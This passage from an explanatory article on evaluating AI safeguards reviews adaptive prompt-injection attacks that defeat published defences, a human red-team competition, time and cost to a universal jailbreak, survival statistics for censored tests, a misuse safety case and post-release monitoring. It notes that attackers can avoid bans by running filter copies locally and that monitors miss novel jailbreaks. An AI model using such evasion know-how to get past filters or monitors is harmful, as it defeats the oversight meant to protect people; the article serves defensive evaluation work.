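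Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack method they thought most likely to beat each defence. Their automated methods proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to improve the next attempts. The researchers also checked the apparent successes by hand, because automated methods can find attacks that score well without working.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Earlier result, or result with fixed attacks | Result with adaptive attacks |
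|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Almost no missed attacks for Data Sentinel, 23% for MELON | Over 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

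The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the MELON results for Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they evaluated each defence using its original test procedure and the procedures differed.

The tests of MELON also give a rough measure of how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full details. A campaign that doesn't tell its testers how the defence works could therefore understate the risk from attackers who have read a published description, although in this case the uninformed attack was already very successful.

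#### The human competition

The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked 10 models and five of the defences. Each challenge gave an agent an ordinary task, and participants had to make it carry out a harmful one as well. The organisers ran every challenge with and without a defence, gave the models false names and didn't tell participants that some models had defences. The seven highest scorers won prizes of $250 to $8,000, totalling $14,600. Whoever found the shortest successful prompt in a challenge won another $200.

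At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and an automated search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. This comparison favours the humans, because it counts a scenario as broken if any of several hundred people broke it, while the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

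The competition's success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well the defences worked. In 17 of 30 pairings of a model with a defence, the rate was higher with the defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate was 9.3% without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. Participants probably reused what they had learned on one version of a challenge when they attacked the other, which is a likelier explanation than the filter making the model easier to attack. The prize for the shortest prompt may also have led them to submit many trimmed versions of the same attack.

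#### What fixed attack sets can show

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks may be very weak evidence that a defence works. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack in the prompt-injection tests even with no added defence, yet the adaptive search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. A tester who added a filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attacks would have recorded a 0% success rate and might have credited the filter.

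Some of the jump from 0% to 75% may come from repetition rather than adaptation, because the fixed attack used a single template, while the search needed only one success in up to 800 queries. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have sent 800 varied attacks that ignored the model's responses. They had less reason to do so, because a real attacker can both repeat and adapt.

Fixed test sets are still useful for checking that a repair works and that a new version hasn't brought back an old weakness. OpenAI reports that, in its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers will look for requests that Astra doesn't refuse, so the remaining 8.5% isn't an estimate of how often they will succeed.

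#### What the study leaves open

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences but left out a promising design, in which an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. They excluded it because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can handle fewer kinds of task, but without them the study doesn't show that every defence fails.

The study also provides little evidence about layered defences, which developers now rely on heavily. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence mainly on its own. They say that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they don't give success rates for the combinations. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards would still stop an attacker who completed one of them. A successful attack on a single filter doesn't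 disprove this. But the developer can't simply multiply the layers' separate success rates, because their failures may be correlated.

The attackers also faced no account bans. In most of the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed about 20 queries or fewer, but a company that banned users after five suspicious requests could make even 20 queries slow and expensive. How much this would help depends on whether the company notices the failed attempts. An attacker who can run a copy of the same filter can also do most of the searching on their own computer, without risking a ban.

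Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A developer also needs to know how much work breaking it would take.

### Time to a successful attack

One way to measure that work is to record how long an attacker takes to succeed, which is particularly useful when a determined attacker nearly always succeeds. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The share of systems it could break therefore couldn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, but the time it took to break them could. The 40-fold difference in expert effort between two of the models is the difference between 10 minutes and over seven hours of work to get answers to requests about biological misuse.

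AISI's most recent published expert time is still the six hours for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the resulting jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The six-hour and seven-hour figures concern different kinds of harm, so they don't show whether safeguards got weaker or stronger between the two tests.

These times also depend on what attackers already know. The 10-minute attack used a vulnerability that was already public, whereas the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes against the same model. The time an expert takes to develop a new attack is therefore a better guide to how long the first break takes than to how long later ones take.

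AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, so expert times probably overstate the danger from a novice working alone. Expert times can also leave out work the expert did earlier. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI's team using its own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. Another attacker would first have to build or obtain such a tool. Anyone who publishes an attack time should state the tester's experience, the tools and published attacks available, and whether the time includes preparation.

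### Testers who never succeed

If a tester works for 20 hours without success, the organiser knows only that success would take more than 20 hours. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving it out makes the system look easier to break than it is, and recording it as a success at 20 hours does the same to a smaller extent.

Suppose that five testers attack a system. Three succeed after 4, 9 and 15 hours, one gives up after 10 hours, and one is still trying when the campaign ends after 20. The average time for the three who succeeded is 9.3 hours. If every tester has the same constant chance of success per hour, the correct estimate of the average is the total time divided by the number of successes:

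(4 + 9 + 10 + 15 + 20) / 3 = 19.3 hours

The two testers who failed add 30 hours to the total but no successes, so the estimate more than doubles.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, doesn't require the chance of success to stay constant. Each time a tester succeeds, the analyst multiplies the estimated share of testers who haven't yet succeeded by the fraction of those still trying who didn't succeed at that moment.

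| Time | What happens | Testers still trying just before | Estimated share without a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | One succeeds | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 9 hours | One succeeds | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 10 hours | One gives up | 3 | 60% |
| 15 hours | One succeeds | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 20 hours | The campaign ends | 1 | 30% |

The estimated median time is 15 hours, because that is when the share without a success first falls below half. The method gives no estimate beyond 20 hours, so the data can't show whether the remaining 30% would succeed the next day or never.

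Both calculations assume that people who stop early would have done as well as those who continue. That is reasonable if someone leaves for another job, but not if she leaves because she has run out of ideas, since she would probably have needed longer than the others. Organisers should therefore ask people why they stopped.

#### Two published examples

Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries their automated search needed, but only for scenarios where it succeeded within 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the published median is 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so the median across all scenarios is more than 800. With Prompt Sandwiching, the published medians for GPT-5 Mini and MetaSecAlign are almost the same, at 38 and 37, although the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini and 99% on MetaSecAlign. The medians alone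 therefore don't show that MetaSecAlign was easier to break.

FAR.AI handled its censored results better when it measured effort in money. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,500 combinations of publicly documented techniques against each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the cost for those two as above $14,200 instead of leaving them out.

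"Above $14,200" is correct for this search, but similar searches could cost less on average. If the chance of success per dollar were constant, searches with an average cost of about $4,700 would still find nothing after spending $14,200 in 5% of cases. Even $4,700 is 82 times the figure for Grok. FAR.AI calls its test "a floor, not a ceiling" because it used only known techniques. An expert who invented a new one might spend much less than $14,200.

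### From effort to risk

Knowing how much time or money an attack takes is useful for a release decision only if the developer can estimate how many people would be willing to spend that much. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might make this estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The one in this paper concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

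The developer first has experts write requests that represent what such a novice would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get these requests answered. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent trying to get past the safeguards. If a member never succeeds, their curve stays at zero until the test ends.

Bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't try. This answers part of what *The Attacker Moves Second* left open, because it measures both bans and jailbreaking by the time they take attackers.

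The next step combines these times with an estimate of how useful the AI would be without safeguards. Suppose that a novice makes *Q* requests a day and that getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days. The novice then reaches the same chance of causing harm, but later:

chance of harm with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of harm without safeguards after r/Q days

The developer averages this chance over how long novices are prepared to keep trying, then multiplies the result by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage from each success. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI to get the risk that the AI adds.

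In an invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year. Each has a 10% chance of success once the AI has answered 40 requests, and no chance before that. At two requests a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards. If 30 of the 100 are willing to continue that long, three succeed on average. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, and only five people would continue for 50 days, the average falls to 0.5. If 0.2 successes a year would be expected without the AI, the safeguards reduce the AI's contribution from 2.8 successes a year to 0.3.

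The developer needs to keep the testers' separate curves, because using only the average time can badly understate the risk. Suppose the extra 30 days is an average of 5 days for half of the novices and 55 for the other half. If 24% would continue for 25 days and 1% for 75, the expected number of successes is 1.25, not 0.5, and most of the risk comes from the novices who can get past the safeguards quickly.

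### What the model assumes about skill and sharing

The safety case requires red-team members to be more competent, on average, than individual novices. They should also have at least the same resources and a strong incentive to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them well for success and giving them no shares in the company. If these conditions hold, the testers should take less time than a typical novice, so the estimate will tend to overstate the risk.

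They also suggest dismissing contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep people motivated. The developer should still keep those contractors' results. Dropping the results makes the safeguards look weaker, which is cautious in a safety case but would distort an estimate of how long testers in general take.

Testing by people who are better than the average novice isn't enough if attackers share what they find. Suppose that experts need 50 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak and amateurs need 5,000, with a constant chance of success per hour. Ten experts who work for 20 hours each would find four on average, while ten thousand amateurs who work for 20 hours each would find 40. The amateurs are 100 times slower, but there are 1,000 times as many of them, and a novice needs only one person to publish a jailbreak.

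The model also assumes that each attempt is independent. Links between attempts don't by themselves change the expected number of successes, which is the sum of each attempt's chance of success. Sharing jailbreaks is a more serious problem because it changes each novice's chance. If a published jailbreak reduced the extra 30 days in the example to almost nothing, the expected number of successes would return to nearly three a year.

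Clymer and colleagues address the sharing of jailbreaks mainly by continuing the tests after release. Red-team members search the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as an attacker might. The developer also simulates what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In the paper's example, the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices need time to use the model's answers, so a developer who can repair the system or restrict access within one month would act in time.

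The three-month delay comes from the illustrative numbers they chose, and the simulation assumes that publishing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, though the news could easily attract more. They acknowledge that the argument also doesn't work for harms that someone could cause within days. They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model. Its main advantage is that the developer has to state how much skill, persistence and sharing it expects, so other people can challenge those numbers.

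### Monitoring and retesting after release

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves, for a general class of tests, that no finite assessment can put a useful limit on the harm from an attacker who holds back until the assessment ends. Any claim that a system is safe must therefore rest partly on monitoring and retesting.

OpenAI already does some of this. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it would run automated red teaming continuously after release, and that it reproduces, fixes and retests each reported jailbreak. For Astra, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and also ran new rounds of automated attacks.

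Monitoring can miss successful attacks, because the attacks that get past a safeguard are often the ones it failed to recognise. If the developer counts only the incidents that its classifiers flag, a successful new jailbreak could leave the count unchanged or reduce it, as attackers abandon the methods that the classifiers catch. The developer also needs sources that don't depend on the classifiers, such as outside reports, searches of the places where people trade jailbreaks, and human review of a random sample of unflagged conversations.
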